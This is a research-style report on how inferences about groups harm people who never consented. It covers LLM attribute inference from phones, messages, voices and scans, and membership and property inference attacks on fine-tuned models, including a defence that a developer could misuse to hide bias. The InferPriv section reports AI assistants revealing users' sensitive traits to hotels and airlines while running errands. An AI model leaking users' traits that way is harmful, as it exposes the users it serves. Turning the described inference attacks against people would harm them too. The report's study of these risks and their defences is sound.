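# Harms to groups from model inferences, and who can consent on a group's behalf

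## What is a harm from an inference about a group?

Organisations routinely make group inferences, which are conclusions about a group, or about a person because they belong to it, drawn from patterns in other people's data. A hospital or an insurer, for example, collects records from some members of a group, trains a statistical model on them, and applies the model to anyone who resembles those members. Medicine and social science could not work without such inferences, and most of them are beneficial or have little effect. Some leave people worse off, as when an insurer raises premiums for everyone who fits a pattern. These cases trouble ethicists and lawyers because the standard safeguard is to ask each person for permission to use their own data, which gives no say to people who supplied none.

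### Leaks and inferences

A leak spreads a fact beyond the place where someone disclosed it. For example, a patient tells her clinic that she has epilepsy, a thief copies the clinic's files, and her employer reads them. But even if she had told no one, somebody could infer her epilepsy by comparing what is visible about her with the records of people who disclosed theirs.

Mühlhoff (2022), in *Predictive Privacy*, illustrates this with Facebook. Some users state their sexual orientation in their profiles. Even a small percentage of more than two billion users makes a training set of millions, from which a model can learn which likes and posts go with which orientation. The platform can then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who left the field blank on purpose. Mühlhoff contrasts this with two older threats, intrusion and re-identification. Intrusion is the theft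 of data. Re-identification is linking an anonymised record back to its owner, as the student Latanya Sweeney did in the 1990s when she found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of "anonymous" hospital records. Both are leaks in which an outsider reads the victim's own record.

Leaks and inferences can be hard to tell apart. In membership inference, an attacker can sometimes tell from how confidently a model responds to a person's record whether that record was in the training data. If the data came from hospital patients, the attacker learns that the person was a patient (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Disclosure*). Despite its name, membership inference belongs with the leaks, because it exposes something about the person's own record.

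In most cases, we can tell whether an inference about a person relied on their own record by removing that record from the data and checking whether the conclusion changes. In an example from *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025), a predictor infers that a person named Asahi is queer. If it would have made the same prediction without Asahi's record, the pattern came from other people; otherwise, the prediction drew on that record. Statistical agencies need this distinction because their purpose is to let the public draw inferences about communities, and *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) says any system for protecting their data should respect it.

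According to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), guidance from the European Data Protection Board also describes a version of the test, which compares the inferences that a full dataset allows with those from a copy that lacks one individual's records. If someone contributed no records, the two copies are identical, so the difference is always zero, however accurate or harmful the conclusion about that person may be.

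Victims also have a harder time showing what happened when a model makes an inference than when it repeats part of its training data, because repeated text is itself evidence. An inference leaves only statistical evidence, and KC and colleagues note that it is difficult to separate from a model's ordinary ability to generalise.

### Three kinds of group

Organised groups, meaning those with recognised decision procedures, can respond collectively to a harm. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe, have a government, and when researchers at Arizona State University reused data from a diabetes study of tribal members to investigate schizophrenia and inbreeding, the tribe sued and the university settled.

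People who carry a particular gene variant are an unorganised group. They share a trait, and many of them know it, but no one can make decisions on the group's behalf. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, an article on experiments that assign whole villages, clinics or workplaces to a treatment, observes that these clusters also often have no legitimate authority to speak for them.

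An algorithmic group exists because a model put its members together. Francis and Francis (2017), in *Data Re-Use and the Problem of Group Identity*, imagine an analysis of de-identified data which shows that people of a certain ethnic background and sex, who lived in a certain area and bought certain products, very probably have an infection without symptoms. This group has no name, and nobody thinks of herself as belonging to it. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* raises the same possibility in genetics, where opaque analysis could sort people into groups without their knowledge.

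### What one person's consent covers

The usual account of consent in research comes from *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979. Its principle of respect for persons requires that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. The report divides valid consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The person must receive the relevant facts, including the purpose, the risks and the freedom to withdraw, must understand them, and must choose without coercion or undue pressure. The commission worried about pressure on prisoners, who might volunteer for research they would refuse outside prison.

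With this kind of consent, each competent adult decides only for herself. If she refuses, the researchers cannot enrol her, even if her refusal prevents the trial from going ahead. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026) stresses the strength of this right. But it covers only her own participation, so she cannot consent for a cousin with the same gene variant. If she takes part and the cousin refuses, a model trained on the participant's data can still make inferences about the cousin.

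### A registry of 200 people

Suppose that 100,000 people live in a region and that 1,000 of them carry a gene variant which raises the risk of heart disease. Of the carriers, 200 join a patient-led registry, meaning a database that people with a condition govern themselves. All 200 give impeccable consent to research. The registry strips out the names and passes the data to a firm, which trains a model to recognise carriers from everyday information such as pharmacy purchases, with its general customer file as the comparison. Then the firm runs the model on the whole region. The model finds 80% of carriers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (These are invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy; the accuracy of real models is a separate matter.)

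If the model works equally well inside and outside the registry, the counts are these:

| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers in the registry | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Carriers who never joined | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| Non-carriers | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,750 | 94,250 |

So the model flags 800 carriers, and 640 of them never joined anything. It also flags 4,950 people who do not carry the variant. The chance that a flagged person really is a carrier follows from Bayes' rule:

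$$P(\text{carrier} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$$

About 14% of the people the model flags carry the trait, even though it finds 80% of carriers. The trait is rare, so false alarms among the many non-carriers outnumber correct detections. A much better model, with a false alarm rate of 1%, would still flag 990 non-carriers, and about 45% of the people it flagged would be carriers.

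The assumption of equal detection is doubtful, since models often do better on the people whose data they were trained on, and volunteers may differ from other patients. But the conclusion hardly depends on it, because even if the model detected all 200 registry members, it would still have to detect 600 people outside the registry to reach 80% overall.

A flag of 14% is weak evidence and still a lot of information. Before the firm built its model, the best guess for any resident was 1%. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes his goal as

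$$\Pr[P(i) \mid \mathcal{M}(D)] \approx \Pr[P(i)]$$

where D is the database, M(D) is whatever its owner releases, and P(i) is some property of person i. In the example the left side is 0.14 for a flagged resident and the right side is 0.01. The goal fails by a factor of fourteen, and it fails for 5,590 people who gave the registry nothing. Dalenius had a term for this, inferential disclosure, which covers any case where someone can guess a characteristic more accurately than before. Statisticians have since given up his goal as unattainable.

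### Who bears the harm

Now let an insurer buy the list and raise premiums for everyone on it.

The 160 flagged registry members pay more. No one leaked their records, which carried no names, yet the insurer still learned the fact that the registry took care to hide. Contributors can also mind what happens to others. Tennison, a data-policy specialist, observed in 2020 that people who donate data may feel responsible for its later uses even when those uses don't affect them.

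The 640 flagged carriers outside the registry are non-contributing members, meaning that the inference applies to them although they gave neither data nor consent. Some may have declined to join because they wanted to keep the matter private. Francis and Francis call such people indirect subjects, by analogy with contagious disease research, where a volunteer who trusts an experimental vaccine too much may take risks and infect someone outside the study.

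The 4,950 non-carriers pay for a variant they do not have. Mühlhoff's account explicitly covers them, because he holds that an incorrect prediction can still wrong someone. In *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) say that inaccurate inferences magnify the damage. The non-carriers are by far the largest class in the example and probably the worst placed to complain, because a carriers' association has little reason to take up their case and they may not know they have one.

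The last possible harm is to the carriers' standing as a group. If people in the region come to think of the variant as expensive, that harms all 1,000 carriers, including the 200 the model missed. Studies of breast-cancer genes in Ashkenazi Jews are a familiar example of this worry. Researchers can keep every participant anonymous but name the community in the paper, leaving readers with the impression that Ashkenazi Jews in general are more prone to the disease. Specialists interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* mostly described group harm as something that happens to the populations a participant belongs to.

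A group can be harmed even when its members are not. Xafis and colleagues imagine an Amazonian tribe that dwindles as its people move to the city and prosper there. An algorithmic group seems to be the reverse case, because a group that nobody has heard of has no reputation to lose, and all the harm comes from decisions about individuals.

The share of the affected group that supplied data can also vary. Tennison distinguishes data "donors" from the "victims" of decisions (a word she admits is wrong where people benefit) and lists how the two sets can relate. They can be the same people, as when Netflix uses its customers' viewing to recommend films to them. Donors can be a sample of those affected, as with a biobank or the registry above, or a larger population, as when health data on everybody is used to find the vulnerable few. The two sets can also overlap partly or be entirely separate.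 For example, if a firm trains an emotion-recognition system on faces from one country and uses it on people in another, nobody in the affected group had any data to withhold.

### Whether the inference itself is a wrong

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven other specialists in privacy and cryptography argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that people like the 640 suffer no loss of privacy. They were defending the US Census Bureau's new data-protection method against a paper that had used the bureau's figures to predict voters' ethnicity from surname and address. They compare such predictions with the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who learns that a Mr S smokes can conclude that his cancer risk is high, but scientists established the link before he was born. If that conclusion violated his privacy, Bun and colleagues argue, all of science would be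 an attack on privacy. The prediction about a voter also changes if she moves house, so it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than anything particular to her.

This is right about where the information comes from, but it is less help to a carrier whose insurance premium has just gone up. Mr S also has an advantage over her, because he knows that he smokes and what people conclude from it. She doesn't know that anyone was looking at her purchases, or which of them revealed that she is a carrier.

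Mühlhoff uses a much broader definition, in which a violation occurs when someone predicts sensitive information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. That may be too broad. Suppose a heart clinic runs the same model and offers a free test to all 5,750 people on the list. It would find 800 of the 1,000 carriers by testing under 6% of the region, while random testing would take about 80,000 tests to find as many. Nobody agreed to that prediction either, and it leads to unequal treatment, but most people on the list would presumably welcome the offer.

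A middle position accepts the statisticians' definition and still counts the harm. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), which concerns artificial records that imitate real ones, 11 of 13 experts accepted that a measure of attribute disclosure should cover only people in the dataset. The same statement adds that accurate prediction about outsiders calls for "a broader ethical framework", so it leaves the problem to be handled elsewhere without dismissing it. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) focuses more directly on what the published numbers reveal about people who share someone's characteristics, and whether that is worth revealing, regardless of whose records were used. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) treats privacy as protection against harmful uses of personal data, such as discrimination or manipulation. On that view, it makes no difference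 to the 640 whether the insurer read about their variant or inferred it. This seems the most useful way to look at the example, because the clinic and the insurer hold the same list but only the insurer harms anyone with it.

The firm in the example had the consent of 200 people and drew conclusions about 100,000. It could not have asked each of the others and let them refuse. Steel considers giving bystanders the same right to refuse as participants, and concludes that this would make nearly all research impossible, because almost every study puts some small risk or burden on outsiders and a single objection would stop it. This leaves open what protects the people who were not asked, and whom the firm could have asked in their place.

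## What can today's models infer that nobody disclosed?

The firm in the registry example had to build its own model from the records of 200 carriers. Many inferences no longer require that step, because a large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing which habits, places and turns of phrase go with which traits. Anyone can now apply those associations to a stranger's posts, photographs or calendar by asking the model a question.

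Robin Staab and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with *Beyond Memorization*, which showed that ready-made language models could infer personal details from ordinary online text whose author had never stated them. Earlier predictions, like those from Facebook likes described above, usually needed a model trained for the purpose. The title refers to an older worry, that a model might repeat passages from its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) also treats memorization and inference as separate risks.

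### From clues to a guess

Someone gives the model a text, a photo or a list of appointments and asks what it suggests about a person. The model connects details in the material with the traits they usually accompany, and returns one guess or several in order of likelihood. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) prints some of the reasoning models gave for such guesses. A model suggested a pregnancy from a calendar entry containing a name and the word "Ultrasound". It used an organisation name in a contact list to conclude that the phone's owner probably belonged to the LDS Church. The owner supplied the calendar entry, but the knowledge that ultrasounds often go with pregnancy came from other people.

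Most clues are weaker than an ultrasound. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, list details that pointed to pregnancy in messages about travel and meals. They include fully cooked food, non-alcoholic drinks, an aisle seat and easy access to a restroom. None of these means much alone. Bayes' rule, written with odds, shows how they add up:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3$$

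A clue's likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more common the clue is among people with a trait than among people without it. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of travellers are pregnant (odds of 1 to 49) and that three clues are each four times as common among pregnant travellers as among others. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds rise by a factor of 64, to 64 to 49, and the probability rises from 2% to about 57%. A language model does not work through this calculation, but the calculation shows why a few ordinary details can be enough to infer a trait.

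It also assumes that the clues are independent, but real clues overlap. Someone who avoids undercooked food may avoid wine for the same reason, so the second clue adds less evidence than its ratio suggests. A clue can also suggest more than one trait. In the InferPriv list, non-alcoholic drinks are a clue to Islam as well as to pregnancy, and a seat near a restroom is also a clue to irritable bowel syndrome.

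Writers can try to remove the clues before they post. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, have a model explain its guess step by step, find the words that contributed most, and rewrite those passages. They then append a short string that makes the model refuse to answer. On open models, whose internals they could use to find that string, the accuracy of the guesses fell from around 50% to below 5%. On closed models they could only use the rewriting. Even when a model refuses to answer, a human reader could still notice any clues that survive the rewriting.

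### What a phone gives away

Radway and colleagues tested what models could infer about real people by building an app, Priva-See, that asks for access to photos, contacts, calendar and location, as many social media apps do. They paid 465 American adults $15 each to install it on their own phones. The app sent ten photos, the current location and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries to two open language models. The models drafted guesses about matters such as health, politics and relationships, and a further step chose the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Each participant then rated the five guesses about them.

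Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% inaccurate. They rated more than half of the inaccurate guesses extremely inaccurate. Location was the most common subject, at 24.7% of guesses, followed by finances at 17.4%. Medical conditions made up 8.5% and mental health 2.6%. One accurate guess was that a participant had a history of ADHD and took Concerta for it.

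The most common errors, a third of the total, involved wrong assumptions about income. Some arose because the model had assumed that a person was as wealthy as their neighbourhood. This is a crude group inference, and the sample was likely to expose it, since 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, against 8.2% of the US population. Other errors attributed a true fact to the wrong person. A model concluded that one participant rode horses because of photos that actually showed the participant's daughter.

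The 48.8% probably overstates the models' ability in some ways. Radway and colleagues did not compare the guesses with ones made without any data, and a guess such as "suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income" would fit many Americans. Some successes were leaks, in the terms of the previous section, rather than inferences. One included a car insurance policy number, which a model can only have copied from something on the phone. On the other hand, the researchers limited themselves to ten photos and about three minutes of computing per person, and they used off-the-shelf models that were already well behind the best ones. They regard their accuracy as a lower bound on what an advertising company could achieve, which seems fair for the harder guesses.

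Many guesses also covered people other than the phone's owner. About 24% were about "you or someone close to you", and others were about a partner, a relative or a child, none of whom had consented.

### What an assistant gives away

People increasingly let AI assistants write to hotels, airlines and colleagues for them, and the assistant may know things that its user would not tell the recipient. In an example from InferPriv, an assistant books a hotel for a man with diabetes. It asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, so the travel coordinator can guess that he has diabetes even though the assistant never mentions it.

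Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They combined ten invented people with ten sensitive traits and ten routine errands, then dropped implausible combinations such as pregnant men, which left 950 test cases. In each case, the assistant's memory held 27 ordinary facts about the person and three records pointing to one trait. Five current models wrote the replies, and another model, which could not see the memory, read each reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which that model named the trait when the three records were absent. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the trait.

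| Model | Named the trait | Trait guessable | Named it, after a privacy instruction | Guessable, after a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Telling the assistant not to overshare sensitive details nearly stopped three of the models from naming the trait, but the trait could still be guessed in 16% to 25% of cases. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not help much. Removing the condition's name from its memory made almost no difference, because a list of medical supplies is enough for it to ask for a fridge.

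The gap between naming and guessing depends partly on how naming was defined. A reply counted as naming the trait only if it used a word from a short list, such as "diabetic". Carrying insulin on board and keeping kosher counted as indirect clues, though most people would say they disclose the trait. The rates also count a case as a leak if any one of five replies gave the trait away, so a single message would leak less often. The recipient was a language model instructed to look for secrets, whereas few hotel clerks would be looking for them.

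Priva-See and InferPriv also measure different things. Radway and colleagues measured how often a model was right when it made a guess, while Huang and colleagues measured how often a model detected a trait that was present. For a rare trait, these rates can differ greatly, as they did in the registry example.

### What a voice gives away

A recording can reveal things about a speaker that the words do not. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures whose speakers had official biographies, and asked 13 audio models about eight traits of the speakers. They kept only labels that a written record supported. To check that the models were using the voice, the researchers also gave them transcripts instead of audio, and accuracy fell below random guessing.

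The nine open models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average. Nothing else came close:

| Trait | Average accuracy, nine open models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% |
| Health status | 42.9% |
| Age | 30.5% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% |
| Accent | 25.9% |
| Income | 25.9% |
| Weight | 25.0% |
| Education | 14.5% |

A few individual scores were much higher. One model reached 61% on income and 58% on education, but only 8% on social stratum, which should be closely related to both. Wang and colleagues compared chance with the best score any model reached on each trait, and with 13 models, some high scores are likely to be luck. The health scores also look odd, because eight of the nine open models scored between 45% and 50% regardless of how well they did on other traits. They may all have been giving the same stock answer.

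Refusals counted as misses, which explains some of the low scores. GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about weight and 94% of those about income, while most open models almost never declined. Lecturers are also an unusual population. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. So far, the evidence supports little beyond the models' ability to infer gender from voice.

### What a medical scan gives away

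Patients provide scans for a diagnosis without knowing what else can be inferred from them. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that models could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Clinicians cannot do this by looking at the images, and the signal is hard to locate within them.

*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict patients' age, sex and race from three existing image models' internal representations of their chest X-rays. The paper reports AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 15,000 patients from one public collection, AUC was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race.

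Askari and Golnari use "exposure" to mean membership inference, which the previous section counted as a leak. They trained 200 small diagnostic models on each representation, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how easily an attacker could tell the patients in that half from the rest. The patients whose age, sex or race the classifier identified most clearly were not the most exposed, as they would have been if demographic signals made patients easier to single out. The correlation was practically zero in all 72 comparisons on that collection, and in the few exceptions in a second collection, those patients were less exposed. Exposure depended instead on how the developers had trained the diagnostic model. With one representation, longer training raised the attacker's AUC from 0.694 to 0.907 without improving the diagnoses.

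So the title is right about membership, but a patient who would rather not state her race has a different worry. The encoding itself exposes her, because a classifier trained on other patients' labels can guess her race from her X-ray. At these accuracies, the guess about race is far from certain, but a guess about sex is nearly always right. When Askari and Golnari tried to erase the demographic signals, simple classifiers recovered much less, but a slightly more complex one still identified sex at 0.994 with the strongest representation.

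Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tests whether medical models use patients' age and sex when they diagnose disease. He examined six models on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and all six encoded age and sex. When he removed those signals, disease predictions got worse in all 12 settings. Removing signs of age might also have removed signs of disease, since glaucoma and ageing, for example, both change the optic disc. To test this explanation, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where he had enough patients, the same sex, so that age and sex no longer predicted who was ill. Within these pairs, removing the signals did not make predictions detectably worse, which suggests that the models had been using age and sex as shortcuts.

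This fairness finding also shows a group inference affecting a diagnosis. A healthy older patient can get a higher glaucoma score partly because other people her age have glaucoma. One of the retinal datasets had only 79 pairs, and its healthy patients were younger than its sick ones, so the shortcut there may reflect the dataset more than the models.

### What a model gives away about its training data

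All these studies look at inferences about one person at a time. None measured how much a model's accuracy depended on data from that person's own group. A group would need to know this before deciding whether to share its data.

The research on property inference does concern whole collections of people. Here the attacker wants a fact about the training data, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. If the dataset has n records, and P is 1 for a record with the property and 0 otherwise, the target is

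$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i, y_i)$$

where x is what the patient wrote and y is the doctor's reply. Researchers had shown such attacks on simpler models since 2013. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, from the same university as InferPriv, built a benchmark for language models that a developer has trained further on specialist data, a step called fine-tuning.

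Researchers fine-tuned models on a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors in two ways. In question-and-answer mode, the model learns to produce only the doctor's replies. In chat-completion mode, it learns the whole conversation, including the patient's words. The simpler of two attacks prompts the model for many sample conversations and counts how many have the property the attacker is looking for. The other assumes that the attacker has similar data. The attacker trains comparison models on datasets in which a known share of conversations has the property, to learn how the model's vocabulary shifts as that share changes.

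The training mode greatly affected estimates of the share of female patients. The researchers prepared datasets that were 30%, 50% and 70% female. When a Llama 3 model had learned whole conversations, counting female patients in its samples gave the share to within about one percentage point. In question-and-answer mode, the same method was off by 6 to 24 points, because patients usually reveal their gender in their own messages and the model had not learned to write those. Its invented patients instead resembled the original model's, which were 63% female. The vocabulary method did better in that mode, with errors of 7 to 11 points.

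Diagnoses appear on both sides of a conversation, so they were easier to recover in either mode. The table gives Llama 3's errors with the counting method.

| Property | True share | Error, chat-completion | Error, question-and-answer | Error with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 4.6 points |
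| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 points | 7.7 points | 10.3 points |

The last column matters because a model might produce plausible shares without having seen the data. The childbirth estimates were poor. The original model almost never produced conversations about childbirth, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it avoid the subject.

A successful attack describes a dataset, which may or may not resemble the wider population. It reveals nothing directly about any one patient, but it changes the starting estimate for everyone known to belong to the group. Suppose outsiders learn that an unusually large share of a clinic's patients have HIV, the researchers' own example of a fact a hospital might want to keep quiet. They can then suspect anyone they see going in, including patients whose records were never in the training data.

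In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, the same team (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence. They take a model that has already learned from the sensitive data and train it a little more, rewarding outputs that move the apparent share towards a harmless figure such as 50% female. With the two standard reward methods they tried, the counting attack's error in chat-completion mode rose from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, about as bad as always guessing 50%. The model answered medical questions as well as before. An older defence, discarding records until the dataset itself has a harmless share, requires access to the original data and a new round of training.

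The protection is incomplete. The vocabulary attack's error rose from about 3 points to 7 or 8, but the attack was still better than guessing, because the new training changes the share of female patients in the output without fully changing how the model uses words. The counting attack also did somewhat better than guessing on requests that the researchers had not used in training. Differential privacy, which protects individual records, offers little help against this kind of attack.

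The defence keeps a hospital's or a company's figures confidential, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also use it to hide a demographic bias in the training data. A patient group might want the figures that show such a bias published.

### Can everything be inferred from everything?

Some legal scholars have drawn drastic conclusions from results like these. Ohm and Peppet considered in 2016 what would follow if "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual". Solove argued in 2023 that the law should regulate data by harm and risk instead of singling out sensitive categories. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call abandoning such categories privacy nihilism and think it rests on an exaggeration.

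Their main objection is to what they call conceptual overfitting, which means inferring a complicated trait from data that represent it poorly because those data are available. They compare it to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Their examples include models that supposedly detect depression from the colours of someone's photos and sexual orientation from the shape of a face. To infer political orientation, for example, a developer collects the profiles of users who state their party, trains a model on everything in those profiles, and applies it to users who state nothing. The model identifies users who resemble the people who declared a party. The developer never has to decide whether that resemblance is the same as having a political orientation, which can be mixed or changing.

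Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. One Priva-See guess inferred from the neighbourhood that a participant was probably a Democrat, and used the area's reputation for diversity to support a guess about involvement in the LGBTQ+ community. This is another example of the streetlight effect, in which a search relies on the information that is easiest to find. The voice models were poor at inferring income and education, traits one would expect a voice to represent badly.

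But an inference can be accurate without a good explanation, so a method that is bad science can still expose a trait someone wants to keep private. Models predict race from chest X-rays well above chance, though nobody had a theory of why that should be possible. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also mention American insurers that use credit scores to set premiums. These insurers don't need to explain why people who pay their bills late should drive badly, as long as the correlation holds on average.

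Their argument is strongest against overconfidence in AI inferences. They accept that inference weakens any rule that depends only on the type of data, and recommend also judging each use by who is sharing the information and for what purpose. But they reject the idea that a model's output deserves belief because it came from AI. This matters to people a model has mislabelled, because an insurer who thinks AI can infer everything has no reason to check the label.

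## Who has been harmed, and in what ways?

An inference about a group does harm when someone acts on it or publishes it. Other people may think less of everyone in the group. Agencies or companies may refuse group members a service or charge them more. Police, prosecutors or fraud inspectors may single them out. A finding may contradict what the group believes about itself. Members may also stop seeing doctors or taking part in research, which harms them more slowly. The table separates harms that have happened from harms that people fear.

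| Route | Documented | Feared, not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Papers that used US children's data to rank racial groups by intelligence | Worse treatment of individuals because of those papers |
| Denied services, worse prices | Dutch tax office's use of second nationality in judging childcare allowance claims | Higher insurance prices because of genetic research on a group |
| Policing and prosecution | Dutch fraud investigations that took nationality into account | Prosecutions for abortion that start from a model's guess |
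| Injury to beliefs | Research that contradicts the Havasupai Tribe's account of its origins | Use of deaf people's data to eliminate deaf communities |
| Withdrawal | The Havasupai ban on Arizona State University; lower research enrolment in US states that restrict abortion | Whole communities closed to research for many years |

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon and had about 650 registered members in 2010. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. According to the Court of Appeals of Arizona's decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the tribe would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately,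 she prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia among the Havasupai.

Researchers took blood from more than 200 members of the Havasupai Tribe between 1990 and 1992. Accounts that run to 1994 put the number at about 400. The diabetes research soon ended. The disease was spreading too fast to be genetic, and Therese Markow, one of the researchers, reported in 1991 that members' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation. But researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, some of them about schizophrenia, inbreeding, or ancient migration from Asia to North America.

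The migration work contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. The inbreeding work described the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood. The schizophrenia work dealt with mental illness, which carried a heavy stigma among the Havasupai, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*.

Whether the researchers breached the donors' consent is still in dispute. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* quotes the form that donors signed, which let the researchers "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The donors believed this meant diabetes. The university's ethics board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, and Markow has said she had permission for wider genetic work, as Harmon (2010) reported in *Indian Tribe Wins Fight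 to Limit Research of Its DNA*. Schizophrenia fits the form's wording, but ancient migration is hard to include because it is not a disorder.

The tribe found out in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. The tribe offered to settle for $50 million, and 52 members offered to settle for $10 million. Both sued. A lawyer's letter said that many of the members were now afraid to go to the health clinic. The trial judge dismissed both cases because the letters gave no facts to support the sums, and she noted that the letter about the clinic did not say which plaintiffs were afraid. The appeals court reversed her decision in 2008, ruling only on the procedural point.

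The parties settled in April 2010, so no court ruled on the consent. Under the terms that the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced, the university returned the blood and apologised. It also opened scholarships to tribal members and agreed to help seek money for a clinic and a high school. Forty-one plaintiffs shared $700,000, or about $17,000 each. The first claimants had asked for $45,000 each in 2003.

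Much of this remedy went to the tribe as a whole, which was possible because the tribe had a council that could negotiate and receive it. Many tribes now also review research proposals themselves, as *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* describes.

### American children and "race science"

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since 2015 with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sponsors it, shares the data, without names, with researchers who apply. McIntire (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* that a group of fringe researchers had obtained the data through Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University.

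The group had started with an older study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. In 2018 Pesta applied for that data to compare the sexes. His collaborator John Fuerst had emailed him that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence. Pesta denies misleading the NIH, and some of the record supports him. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), a later application named intelligence as a trait of interest and proposed separate analyses of white and African American samples.

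In a 2019 paper, the group estimated each child's ancestry from DNA and compared it with test scores. They concluded that mixed-race children with more European ancestry were more intelligent and that genes were probably part of the reason. The Philadelphia data did not include skin colour, so the researchers guessed it from the children's genes with an online tool, an example of the attribute inference described in the previous section. Their only measure of social background was the parents' education. A correlation like this cannot separate the effects of genes from those of income, schooling or discrimination, which also vary with ancestry in the United States. Mainstream geneticists reject the paper's conclusion.

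A later paper by Fuerst ranked ethnic groups using ABCD data, with as few as 17 children in a group. IQ scores typically have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of 17 children has a margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 7 \text{ points}$$

in either direction, before any question about whom the sample represents. That is enough to reorder much of such a ranking by chance.

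The group did not identify any child. It broke rules in the data agreement that bound Pesta, his university and the NIH. An NIH committee checks each application against what participants consented to, so using the data for a purpose not in the application also bypasses their consent. Several families told McIntire that they would never have agreed to take part if they had known. But the harm to Black Americans did not depend on the breach. If Pesta had described the whole plan honestly and the NIH had approved it, the papers would have made the same claims about the same people, nearly all of whom had given no data.

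The sanctions came late. In September 2019 the NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data, but about a year later, with its investigation still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, the harshest penalty it had imposed until then. The university dismissed him in 2022, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. By then the data had spread, and Fuerst and others continued to publish.

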